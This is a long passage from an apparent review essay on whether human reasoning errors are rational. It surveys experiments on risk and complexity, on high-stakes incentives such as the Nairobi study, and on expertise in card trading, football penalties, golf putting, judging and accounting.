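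The result is mathematical, not a study of readers, and it depends on the range of newspapers that the quantum formula allows. It justifies reading a friendly newspaper only for people who change their minds when that newspaper disagrees with them. Many people don't respond to unwelcome evidence that way. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one on each side. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better, and both said they had become more convinced of that view.

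It can be reasonable to doubt a surprising result. If a thermometer shows 40 °C while snow is falling, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Similarly, people with good grounds for an opinion may reasonably look harder at a study that contradicts it. This explains why the two groups rated the studies differently, but it explains less well why the studies together made both groups more confident in their opinions. Both groups knew they had seen evidence on each side, and a person who allowed for their own reluctance to accept half of it would have changed their confidence very little.

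### Risk or complexity

If thinking takes effort, some choices that look like attitudes to risk may instead reflect difficulty with the problem. In gambling experiments, people typically overvalue a small chance of winning and undervalue a large one. They also give too much weight to a small chance of losing and too little to a large one. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern, and Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains it by how people weigh probabilities. A related finding, loss aversion, is that people give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

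Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns would appear without any risk. His participants put a value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. A lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, while a "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes, which for this set is a certain $22.50. Attitudes to risk can't change the value of a certain $22.50, so any other valuation of this mirror is a mistake.

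People valued lotteries and mirrors very similarly. The fourfold pattern was about 97 per cent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion about 80 per cent as strong. Those who showed the patterns most with lotteries tended to show them most with mirrors (correlation 0.62), and only 14 per cent of participants showed them with lotteries alone. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference is a mistake people make when something is hard to value. He allowed that the mistake might be sensible, given the effort of working out the value.

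Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in 2025 that many participants had misunderstood the task, an argument Simonsohn sets out on the blog Data Colada. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about how the lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75 per cent made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In Oprea's data, 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent valuations, for example putting a higher value on a 10 per cent chance of $25 than on a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

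Confusion alone would also produce the fourfold pattern. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 gives about $12.50 on average, which is too high for a set worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50. A careless participant therefore looks like one who overweights small probabilities.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were there to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants went through them. He also showed that the pattern remains among participants who made no errors on the questions when the mean valuation of the mirrors is used instead of the median. About three quarters of these participants' mistakes in valuing the mirrors went in the direction prospect theory predicts.

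The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If most people value a mirror correctly and a minority answer carelessly, the median will be correct and the mean will be off in this direction, because a set worth $2.50 leaves much more room for answers that are too high than too low. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55 per cent of participants put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10, a far higher share than Simonsohn's figure for incoherence. Sohn also reports that people who avoided this mistake valued mirrors much closer to their true worth.

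An experiment in which people choose between two options avoids the problem, since random choices would split evenly. Such experiments have produced conflicting results. Wu found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but found no such difference with mirrors. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people's choices over mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical. On the present evidence, people do misjudge the value of complicated options even when no risk is involved, but Oprea's data do not show that these mistakes explain most of prospect theory.

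### Whether any behaviour could fail the test

The main objection to resource rationality is that almost anything can count as optimal under it. Nobody directly observes how much effort a thought takes, so a theorist can explain an apparent error by assuming an amount of effort that would make avoiding it not worthwhile. In the anchoring example, some amount would justify any stopping point. If someone stops with 5 points of error left, we can say that each adjustment must take between 2.5 and 5 units of effort. If they stop with 20 points left, it must take between 10 and 20. A theorist can also change the assumed goal, the methods the mind can use, or the environment to which people are supposedly adapted.

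Economists faced this difficulty when they began to say that people maximise utility. Pothos and Pleskac (2022) recall in *Rethinking Rationality* that it was easy to justify behaviour after the fact as long as nobody had settled what utility was. The axioms of expected utility theory solved this by stating in advance which patterns of choice would violate the theory. Lieder and Griffiths recognise a related problem, which is that infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour. They narrow the choice by assuming optimality. This is useful for building theories, but if the assumption guides the choice of theory, the theory's fit with past results is weak evidence that people are rational.

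A theory of this kind becomes testable when researchers estimate the costs from one observation and use them to predict another. Under the model, stopping with 5 points left implies that each adjustment costs the person between 2.5 and 5 units. If the penalty for each point of error then doubles, the next adjustment would gain 5 units and be worth making, but the one after it would gain only 2.5 and would not be worth making. The model therefore predicts exactly one more adjustment, and a person who made none, or three, would refute it.

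The anchoring experiments by Lieder and his colleagues came closest to a risky test, because people might not have responded at all to the penalties for time and error. The recognition heuristic also made a risky prediction. Sixteen of the 22 Chicago students had compared every pair of the 30 largest German cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer used only the names these 16 recognised, not their answers, to predict how accuracy would rise or fall as the test grew from the 2 largest cities to all 30. Twenty-six of the 28 predicted changes were in the right direction. Oppenheimer's objection still applies, since students who knew that the famous cities were large would have produced much the same changes. Take-the-best was tested on cases that had played no part in setting it up, but this measures the rule's accuracy, not whether people use it. Dorst's account could have failed if the two groups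 in his coin experiment had not diverged.

Brody and his colleagues have not yet tested their model this way. To do so, they would have to measure how strongly people believe something and how reliable they think several sources are, use this to predict which source each person will choose, and then check whether people who choose a friendly source change their minds when it disagrees with them.

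People can respond to costs in the right direction, for example by adjusting more when errors are costly, without stopping at the best point. Someone who always made one adjustment too few would also respond in the right direction, making four adjustments when each costs 1, two when each costs 3 and one when each costs 8. The anchoring experiments are good evidence that people are sensitive to the costs of time and error, but to show that people stop at the best point, researchers would have to measure those costs independently.

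## Whether higher stakes remove the errors

If people make mistakes because more thought isn't worth the trouble, they should make fewer when more is at stake. Economists have often made this argument. In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler quoted a remark his colleagues made when dismissing psychologists' experiments: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." He pointed out that only evidence could show whether this was true.

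The remark combines two claims, that higher stakes make people try harder and that trying harder leads them to the right answer. The first can be true without the second. A large prize will make someone who knows no Finnish spend longer on a Finnish sentence, but it won't help them translate it. If both claims are true, participants in the usual experiments were not trying hard enough, and step 4 of the argument fails. If people try harder and still make the same mistakes, step 5 becomes stronger, because lack of effort no longer explains the errors.

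### Early attempts to pay for better answers

In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles like this one. The safer gamble gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier one gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average, the first is worth $3.86 and the second $3.85. Many people chose the safer gamble but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

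In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed reasons the result might be spurious, including low pay, confusion and psychologists' reputation for deceiving participants. Some participants received a flat fee, while others played gambles for real money. Preference reversals were at least as common among those who played for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also tried real payments in 1973, and *Preference Reversals* (2010) notes that the overall rate changed little in either study.

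Cox and Grether found in *The preference reversal phenomenon* that repetition had more effect than payment. They had people bid for gambles in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid what the gamble is worth to you. In the first round, with or without payment, some people chose one gamble but bid more for the other. By the fifth round, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices.

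Psychologists seldom paid participants for correct answers. In *Experimental practices in economics*, Hertwig and Ortmann (2001) examined 186 experiments that one journal of decision research had published between 1988 and 1997. Only 48 offered payment for performance, and only ten of these tested whether payment mattered. Where it did, it usually improved people's answers. In one of the ten, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues nearly eliminated preference reversals by paying people and having them judge each pair of gambles in two ways at once rather than separately. Hertwig and Ortmann also looked at 106 studies of base rates and found only three that had paid for accuracy, one of them doubtful. They suggested that psychologists who study decisions should consider paying participants, and proposed running experiments both with and without payment.

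Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies of payment in many kinds of task. The most common result was that payment did not change average performance, though it often reduced the spread of answers, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. Moving from no payment to a small one made a difference more often than raising an existing payment. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which people broke a principle of rational choice at low stakes and obeyed it at high ones.

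Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results with what they call cognitive capital, the knowledge and methods a person brings to a task. Effort helps only if the person has the right methods to apply. In a study by Robert Libby and Marlys Lipe, people studied 28 accounting checks and later tried to remember them. Those paid for each correct answer worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. But payment hardly helped (16.3 against 15.8) when people only had to pick out the checks from a longer list, because recognising something takes little effort, unlike searching one's memory.

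Trying harder can even make people less accurate. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades which students had won honours, and gave them a formula that was right 70 per cent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66 per cent right. Those who could earn ten cents per correct prediction abandoned it more often and got 63 per cent right.

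Most of these payments were small, so an economist could still argue that people would answer correctly if enough money were at stake.

### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether higher stakes remove errors with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for much larger prizes. The prize for a correct answer was zero, 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings. The median participant reported a monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

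The students worked on four kinds of problem:

- They estimated probabilities in the breast cancer problem and a similar one about a car accident. One used percentages, and the other used counts with a diagram.
- They did two selection tasks, one about a deck of cards with numbers and colours, and one about a bar that must not serve alcohol to anyone under 18.
- They answered two questions from Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. One was the bat and the ball. The other said that five nurses take five minutes to measure the blood pressure of five patients, and asked how long ten nurses would take with ten patients. (The answer is five minutes.)
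- They made estimates after seeing an irrelevant number, which they worked out from their year of birth and the last digit of their phone number. It was always 19 or 20, or else 80 or 81. They might then say whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, before giving their own estimate.

Each student first answered two questions on one kind of problem without payment, then learned that they could earn a bonus on two questions of another kind. The experimenters randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of 130 or 13,000 shillings, so comparing these two groups is a proper experiment. The unpaid questions always came first, so practice or fatigue could also explain any difference between unpaid and paid answers.

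The table shows the share of correct answers. For the probability problems, Enke and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within five percentage points of the figure that Bayes' rule gives. The last column compares the time students spent at the two rates of pay.

| Task | Unpaid | 130 shillings | 13,000 shillings | Extra time at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 34% | 38% | 48% | 35% |
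| Base rates, percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Base rates, counts and diagram | 25% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Selection task, deck of cards | 12% | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Selection task, bar | 53% | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Students took about as long with the small bonus as with none. With the large one they took 39 per cent longer on average, so the higher stakes made them try harder. But the large bonus produced a statistically significant improvement over the small one only on the reflection test. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40 per cent in the bar problem to about 90 per cent in the base-rate problem with percentages.

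The large bonus also did not reduce anchoring, although students spent 24 per cent longer on those questions. Increasing the irrelevant number from 20 to 80 raised the average estimate by about 30 points at either rate of pay.

The study had enough participants to rule out large improvements on the hardest problems. The 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude gains of more than 4 percentage points on base rates with percentages and more than 3 on the deck of cards. The intervals are wider for the more familiar versions, where the gain could be as high as 18 points for base rates and 14 for the bar problem. Money may therefore help somewhat when people already have a useful way to think about a problem, as they do with the bar problem's drinking rule.

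Before publishing the results, Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to predict them. These 68 forecasters saw how the unpaid participants had performed and could win $100 for the best predictions. On average, they expected performance to rise by about a quarter with the small bonus, and by another quarter with the large one. More than half of their predictions fell outside the 95 per cent confidence interval for the actual result, and nine tenths of those were too high. But they correctly predicted that the errors would not disappear.

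There is little reason to think the Nairobi students were unusual or doubted that they would receive the money. When they were not paid, they got 34 per cent of the reflection questions right, compared with 36 per cent on the same questions across 118 studies, mostly of Americans and Europeans. About two thirds of them later recalled the size of the bonus exactly.

Across all the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a question were about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Each question had an even chance of being the one that counted for the bonus, so if the extra minute caused this gain, it was worth 13,000 × ½ × 0.01 = 65 shillings at the higher rate. The median student earned 75 shillings an hour, assuming they worked 160 hours a month. A minute's thought would therefore have earned nearly as much as an hour's work, yet students added only about 72 seconds per question.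 At the lower rate, the minute was worth two thirds of a shilling, about half of what they would earn in that time, so it made sense to stop.

The gain may reflect differences between students rather than the extra minute, in which case more time might not have helped. Students were also confident in their answers, averaging 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for both the reflection test and the selection tasks, and their confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to look for a better one. Enke and colleagues conclude that people mostly lack "the right way of looking at the problem", which is hard to gain through extra effort.

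They also regard the anchoring result as a direct refutation of Lieder and Griffiths's model, in which people adjust further from an anchor when more is at stake. Lieder could reply that students knew so little about the distance to Jupiter that further thought would not have helped. That would explain why they stopped, but the model would no longer explain why a random number moved their estimates by 30 points, because the effect would come from their lack of knowledge rather than from a sensible use of their time. The model's predictions held in experiments that penalised time and error directly, so it may describe only problems on which extra thought helps.

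### Small gains from pay, larger ones from instruction

Payment seems to improve scores on the reflection test. In *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, Yechiam and Zeif used only studies that had compared paid and unpaid groups directly, with 2,836 participants in all, and found that payment improved scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Enke and colleagues found a gain of the same size when they raised the bonus a hundredfold. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, had earlier found no effect of payment in results from 118 studies with 44,558 participants, but studies that pay can differ from studies that don't in many other ways.

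Payment also slightly reduces the conjunction fallacy. In pooled experiments with 3,276 participants, about 45 per cent of unpaid participants and 55 per cent of paid ones answered correctly. The size of the payment made no detectable difference. Lack of effort therefore explains only a small part of the errors in the standard experiments.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tested whether payment or instruction makes people less likely to see a cause where there is none. Their participants played doctors who had to decide, for each of 30 patients, whether to give a new medicine. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the medicine was useless, but people in such experiments tend to think it works. Some participants were offered a £2 bonus on top of a £1 fee, less two pence for every point they gave the medicine on a scale from 0 to 100.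 The bonus made no difference to the ratings, whether participants learned of it before seeing any patients or just before giving the rating. Instructions on how to judge whether one thing causes another did reduce the error, at least in conditions that normally make it large.

The bonus was small, but the experiment also showed that a cost can help without making people think harder. Participants who were told that the budget for the medicine was tight treated fewer patients, saw more of them recover untreated, and rated the medicine less highly. The tight budget apparently helped by changing which evidence they collected.

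*Jokers in the deck* suggests that people also lack a good method for a card game psychologists use to measure risk taking. Players turn over cards to collect points, but a losing card costs them points and ends the round. The study found that people turned over about as many cards when they could earn a dollar for every 100 points as when they couldn't. The best strategy would have earned an average bonus of $26.10, but most players turned over too many cards and finished with a negative score.

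### Where money changes behaviour

Large sums do change behaviour in some other experiments, but often without correcting a mistake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject unfair offers when the sum is small. Enke and colleagues cite three studies in which behaviour at high stakes moved closer to what economists predict for selfish players, who would accept any positive amount. A person who turns down $1 out of $10 but accepts $1,000 out of $10,000 has not necessarily reasoned better the second time, because refusing the larger offer would cost them $1,000 instead of $1.

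People also take fewer risks when the gambles are real. Camerer and Hogarth found this in most of the studies where payment affected risk taking, and Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became more cautious as real prizes grew. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people describe themselves as bolder and more generous than they are when no money is at stake. In one study, 31 per cent of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9 per cent did so when they had to pay.

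People make one clear mistake less often when they are paid more. Suppose a red light comes on 60 per cent of the time and a green one 40 per cent, in random order, and people bet on each flash. Someone who always bets on red wins 60 per cent of the time. Many people instead bet on red about 60 per cent of the time, and so win only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. When experimenters raise the payments, people bet on red more often. Camerer and Hogarth think that people vary their bets out of boredom, and that money makes the boredom worth bearing. If so, higher stakes help here because people already have the better method and need only a reason to use it.

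In some strategic games, higher stakes also increase the share of people who play as game theory predicts, according to several studies that Enke and colleagues cite. Camerer and Hogarth had found that higher stakes changed average behaviour in games and markets little, though they reduced the variation around it. The games differ greatly in difficulty, which may explain some of the disagreement.

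Very high stakes can make people perform worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. Camerer and Hogarth report that professional basketball players make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy and colleagues describe similar results in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009). In India, people who could win several months' worth of spending did worse at games of memory, creativity and physical skill than those who played for less. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students who could win up to $300 pressed keys faster than students who could win up to $30, but did worse at a puzzle that involved adding numbers.

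The Nairobi students did slightly worse at the higher rate of pay on the two most abstract problems, but these differences could easily be due to chance, so choking probably doesn't explain why the large bonus failed to help them. Self-consciousness harms skills that people normally perform automatically, such as a practised throw, and few people have a practised method for Wason's cards.

### Waiting, asking and refusing

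In all these experiments, people had to answer alone and soon. Outside the laboratory, someone buying a house can take a few days to think, read about mortgages, hire a surveyor, ask a relative who has bought one, or keep renting. Defenders of human reasoning can therefore accept that money does little to improve answers given on the spot, but argue that high stakes lead people to take more time and draw on what others know.

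This argument is better than the economists' original remark, and some critics of that remark support it. Camerer and Hogarth write that experiments measure only short-run effects, because participants have no chance to take classes, seek advice or practise. Hertwig and Ortmann add that a beginner facing a major decision can often start with a small commitment or hold something in reserve. Laboratory evidence also suggests that practice and instruction could help. Repetition removed most preference reversals in Cox and Grether's auctions, and instruction helped where a £2 payment did not. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of practice has about the same effect as at least tripling the pay.

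The freedom to decline a bet also matters. The students in Nairobi lost nothing but the chance of a bonus if they answered wrongly, so guessing was always better than leaving the question blank. If a right answer had won 13,000 shillings and a wrong one had lost the same amount, anyone who thought they had less than an even chance of being right would have done better to decline. People who know which of their judgments are unreliable could avoid many costly mistakes this way without reasoning any better.

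But people have to suspect a mistake before they refuse, wait or ask for help, and the Nairobi students were very confident of answers that were often wrong. Earlier experiments with the bat-and-ball problem give the defender of human rationality some hope, since students who got it wrong were less sure of their answer than of their answer to a simpler problem. Many people also follow a routine for large purchases, such as hiring a surveyor, whether or not they have doubts. But someone facing an unfamiliar decision with a tempting answer may have no routine to follow and feel no doubt.

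Advice helps only if the adviser reasons better than the person asking. A woman with a positive mammogram has a lot at stake and will naturally ask a doctor what it means, but most of the doctors in Eddy's report greatly overestimated the chance of cancer. Some advisers also profit when the person they advise decides badly.

Practice may not carry over to a new problem either. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which people bid for an object of unknown value that was worth the same to everyone. In such auctions, the winner is often the person who overestimated the value most. Groups of three learned to bid more cautiously. When Kagel and Levin raised the number of bidders to six, which makes overpaying more likely, people should have lowered their bids further, but they raised them.

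Finally, some decisions cannot be delayed, and some of the most important outcomes in a life come from many small choices. People rarely consult an adviser about a single cigarette or one month without saving, because each matters little by itself.

Researchers could test the defender's claim by extending the Nairobi experiment. They would randomly assign people to low or high stakes, and either to answer at once and alone or to have a week. People given the week could look things up, practise, consult anyone they liked, or take a small fixed sum instead of answering. The problems would have to be new so that nobody could look up the solutions. If the defender is right, raising the stakes should reduce errors much more among people given the week. The researchers should also record who asked for help. If the people who were most wrong were the least likely to ask, the freedom to wait and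 consult would mainly help people who made fewer errors anyway.

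## Experience, expertise and behaviour outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, many people make the same sort of decision for years rather than a week, see the results, and either improve or take up other work. If experience removes the errors, step 6 of the argument fails, because we can learn little about experienced people from experiments on beginners.

### Beginners in an unfamiliar task

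The economists Steven Levitt and John List made the best-known case for this doubt about external validity. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), they name five things besides money that affect behaviour in an experiment: moral considerations, the knowledge that someone is watching, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. They add that participants usually have less experience of the task than people have in ordinary life, and cannot ask friends or experts for advice.

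Their main example is List's study of generosity among sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, a buyer offered a price and the dealer then decided how good a card to hand over. Dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more. List then sent buyers to make similar offers at a card show, where the dealers did not know anyone was studying them. There, dealers gave better cards for higher offers only when the buyer could have the card's quality checked and might come back.

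Levitt and List (2007), in *On the generalizability of lab behaviour to the field*, extend the argument to tasks in which doing the right thing and making money do not conflict, which include most problems of reasoning. They argue that errors in such tasks are less common outside the laboratory because people learn from practice, and because those who keep making mistakes leave or never get in. The fullest version of this argument is in their working paper, *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?* (2006).

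The overbidding in Kagel and Levin's auctions, which economists call the winner's curse, illustrates both. When James Cox and colleagues let people choose whether to take part in such auctions, the worst overbidders tended to stay out. Glenn Harrison and List found that professional bidders avoided the curse in their own trade but often overpaid, as students do, when the experimenters put them in unfamiliar roles. Some Wall Street firms have also screened applicants with a well-known probability puzzle, and John Mack of Morgan Stanley once said of his traders, "If they can't take a loss, they can't trade."

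Ortmann and Spiliopoulos think that researchers who took the comparison between cognitive biases and optical illusions seriously should have expected errors in reasoning to be rare outside the laboratory and to do little harm. People are seldom fooled by the Müller-Lyer lines outside a psychology book, and they rarely suffer for it when they are.

That expectation needs evidence, because choices can also be harder outside the laboratory. Levitt and List note that sophisticated sellers may design the choices they offer so as to profit from ordinary buyers' mistakes, whereas a psychologist gains nothing from a participant's wrong answer. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) argues that field experiments do not replace laboratory ones, because the laboratory can isolate a cause and a field experiment can measure its effect in a working market.

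### Card traders

The most influential evidence that experience removes an error comes from a study that List ran at a sports-card show in Florida and published in 2003. He gave 148 people a souvenir for filling in a short questionnaire, choosing at random between a ticket stub from the baseball game at which Cal Ripken Jr. broke a record for consecutive appearances and a certificate marking Nolan Ryan's 300th win. He then offered each person the chance to swap it for the other souvenir.

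If people simply keep the souvenir they like better, the swap rates among those given the ticket stub and those given the certificate should add up to 100 per cent, whichever souvenir is more popular. If 70 per cent prefer the stub, for example, 30 per cent of those given the stub will swap it, and 70 per cent of those given the certificate will. A lower total means that people are reluctant to part with whatever they have, which economists call the *endowment effect*.

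| | Swapped the ticket stub | Swapped the certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 dealers | 45.7% | 43.6% | 89.3% |
| 74 visitors | 20.0% | 25.6% | 45.6% |

The dealers came close to 100 per cent, while the visitors fell far short. Among the visitors, 47 per cent of the 30 who usually made at least six trades a month accepted the swap, compared with 7 per cent of the 44 who traded less. List reported in 2004 that experienced traders also swapped mugs and chocolate bars freely, so they had learned something more general than the price of baseball souvenirs.

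Traders might show less of the endowment effect only because people who part easily with their possessions become traders, not because trading teaches them anything. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, acknowledges that earlier studies could not rule this out. He therefore ran an experiment that gave people trading experience, and concluded that experience alone can remove the effect. This is the right kind of test, and it supports the learning explanation.

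But market experience does not always reduce the reluctance to trade. In 2014 Coren Apicella and colleagues offered similar swaps to the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. Those in isolated camps traded about half the time, as the standard requires. Those who lived near tourists and regularly bought and sold things traded only about a quarter of the time. Occasional dealings with strangers may teach people to hold on to what they have, since a stranger who proposes a swap may know something they don't. The infrequent traders in Florida may have had the same suspicion, which would make their refusals cautious rather than foolish.

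Other errors also persist despite experience. In 2002 List found that professional dealers, like their customers, bid less for ten good cards and three poor ones than for the ten good cards alone when each person saw only one of the sets. In 2005 Michael Haigh and List offered professional futures and options traders from the Chicago Board of Trade a gamble that paid well on average. People tend to bet less on such a gamble when they see the result of every round than when they see results three rounds at a time, because they notice more of the losses. The professionals showed this pattern more strongly than students did.

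### Penalty kicks

In football, a penalty kick is nearly over by the time the goalkeeper can see where the ball is going, so both players have to choose a side at about the same moment. If a kicker always aimed for the same corner, goalkeepers would always dive there. According to game theory, each player should therefore choose sides unpredictably and in exact proportions.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches played between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. The table shows how often the kicker scored. A player's "strong side" is the side where they naturally kick harder and straighter.

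| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weak side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's strong side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims for his weak side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kicker aims for his strong side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

A goalkeeper should dive to the weak side just often enough that the kicker does equally well with either aim. If he does so a fraction *g* of the time, then

58.3*g* + 95.0(1 − *g*) = 92.9*g* + 69.9(1 − *g*)

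which gives *g* = 42 per cent. The same reasoning from the other end tells the kicker to aim for his weak side 39 per cent of the time. In the matches, goalkeepers dived to that side 42 per cent of the time and kickers aimed there 40 per cent of the time. The players scored at about the same rate with either aim, and their choices showed no pattern from one penalty to the next that an opponent could have used. Pierre-André Chiappori, Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had reached similar conclusions from 459 French and Italian penalties in 2002.

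However, Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that goalkeepers almost never stay in the middle for penalty kicks, although those who did saved a third of the kicks, more than twice the rate of those who dived. This estimate is rough because goalkeepers stayed put for only about 18 of the 286 kicks. In 2014 Erman Misirlisoy and Patrick Haggard reported that goalkeepers in World Cup and European Championship shootouts tended to dive the other way after several kicks in a row to one side, as if the run had to end. Sebastian Braun and Ulrich Schmidt disputed that analysis the following year.

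Researchers have also asked whether the skill is general. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had Spanish professionals play laboratory card games that called for the same kind of mixing, and reported that they played almost as the theory requires while students did not. When John Wooders re-examined the data in 2010, he found that footballers who had played a card too often in the first half of the session tended to play it too seldom in the second. Their overall totals were therefore close to the right figure, but an opponent could have exploited the pattern, and in this respect the students were nearer to the theory. In the same year Levitt, List and David Reiley tested professional American soccer players, poker players and bridge players, and found that no group played as the theory predicts. The kickers seem to have mastered penalties without acquiring a general ability to be unpredictable.

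### Putting for par

Professional golfers get about as much practice, feedback and money as any group that researchers have studied. Each hole has a *par*, the number of strokes that a good player should need, and finishing in one stroke fewer is a *birdie*. In most professional tournaments, the player with the fewest strokes over 72 holes wins, so a putt that saves a stroke is worth the same whether it is for par, birdie or any other score.

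In a 2011 article, Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer examined more than 2.5 million putts from the American professional tour, using laser measurements of each ball's position. Golfers holed putts for birdie about two percentage points less often than comparable putts for par, and they tended to hit the birdie putts less hard. Pope and Schweitzer attribute this to loss aversion. A player who misses a par putt falls below the expected score and feels this as a loss, so he takes more care over par putts. A professional may have about 45 birdie putts in a tournament, so a difference of two points on each adds up to about one stroke. Pope and Schweitzer estimated that this cost the top 20 players a combined total of about $1.2 million a year in prize money.

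Birdie putts might be harder for reasons the laser does not record. A player who reaches the green early has often hit a long shot and may know less about the slope. Pope and Schweitzer tested several such explanations, for example by comparing putts from almost the same spot on the same green, and the gap between birdie and par putts remained. In 2021 Ryan Elmore and Andrew Urbaczewski found further support at two US Open holes, one at Pebble Beach and one at Oakmont, which the organisers had changed from par five to par four while leaving them almost the same length. Players took fewer strokes after the change.

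### Judges, loan officers and umpires

In 2016, Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue looked for the gambler's fallacy outside casinos, among people whose job is to decide one case after another. If the cases arrive in an order unrelated to their merits, a judge who has just said yes should be as likely as before to say yes again.

- American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. They grant it in roughly three cases in ten.
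- Indian loan officers reviewed files of real past applications in an experiment. When their pay did not depend on accuracy, officers who neither approved nor refused nearly everything were about 8 points less likely to approve an application after approving the one before. Rewards for accuracy made the effect much smaller.
- Baseball umpires decide whether a pitch that the batter leaves alone passed through the strike zone. They were about 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous pitch, and the effect was more than twice as large for pitches near the edge of the zone.

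The bias that misled the first hot-hand researchers, which makes streaks look rarer than they are, could produce this result even if nobody made the mistake. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating each person's leniency only from earlier decisions. Etan Green and David Daniels have argued that umpires who change their strike zone with the count are acting in line with Bayes' rule, because pitchers aim differently when they are ahead or behind. But Chen and colleagues compared pitches thrown at the same count, so this probably explains little of their result.

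The judges' reasons are less clear. They may think three deserving applicants in a row are too many, or an ordinary claim may look weak beside the strong one they have just heard. Chen and colleagues think the first explanation fits better. On either account, an applicant's chances depend partly on who came before. The effect was weaker among more experienced decision makers.

### Accountants

The professionals in these cases may have lacked the right training. Certified public accountants in the United States pass examinations in numerical subjects, study expected utility theory, and take 80 hours of further training every two years. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, compared 259 of these accountants, who averaged 11 years in practice, with 648 students. Everyone answered two framing problems, the disease problem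 and one about business, with one stated in gains and the other in losses.

They also answered the two questions that make up the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Removing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so expected utility theory requires the same choice each time.

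| Share choosing the riskier option | Students | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Framing problem, gains | 30% | 42% |
| Framing problem, losses | 65% | 78% |
| Allais, with the certain $1 million | 54% | 55% |
| Allais, without it | 90% | 85% |

The accountants took more risks than the students in the framing problems, but the wording shifted their choices by 36 points and the students' by 35. In both groups, the effect was slightly smaller for business problems than for the disease problem. More than half the people in each group gave consistent answers to the Allais questions. If the others had merely been careless, their inconsistencies should have run equally in both directions, but among the accountants 92 went in the direction Allais described and 18 in the other.

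Both groups also did unusually well on Frederick's reflection test, with about a third solving all three problems, twice the usual share. Framing effects appeared at every score level, and among the students they grew as scores rose. This counts against the view that such effects come from people who don't stop to think.

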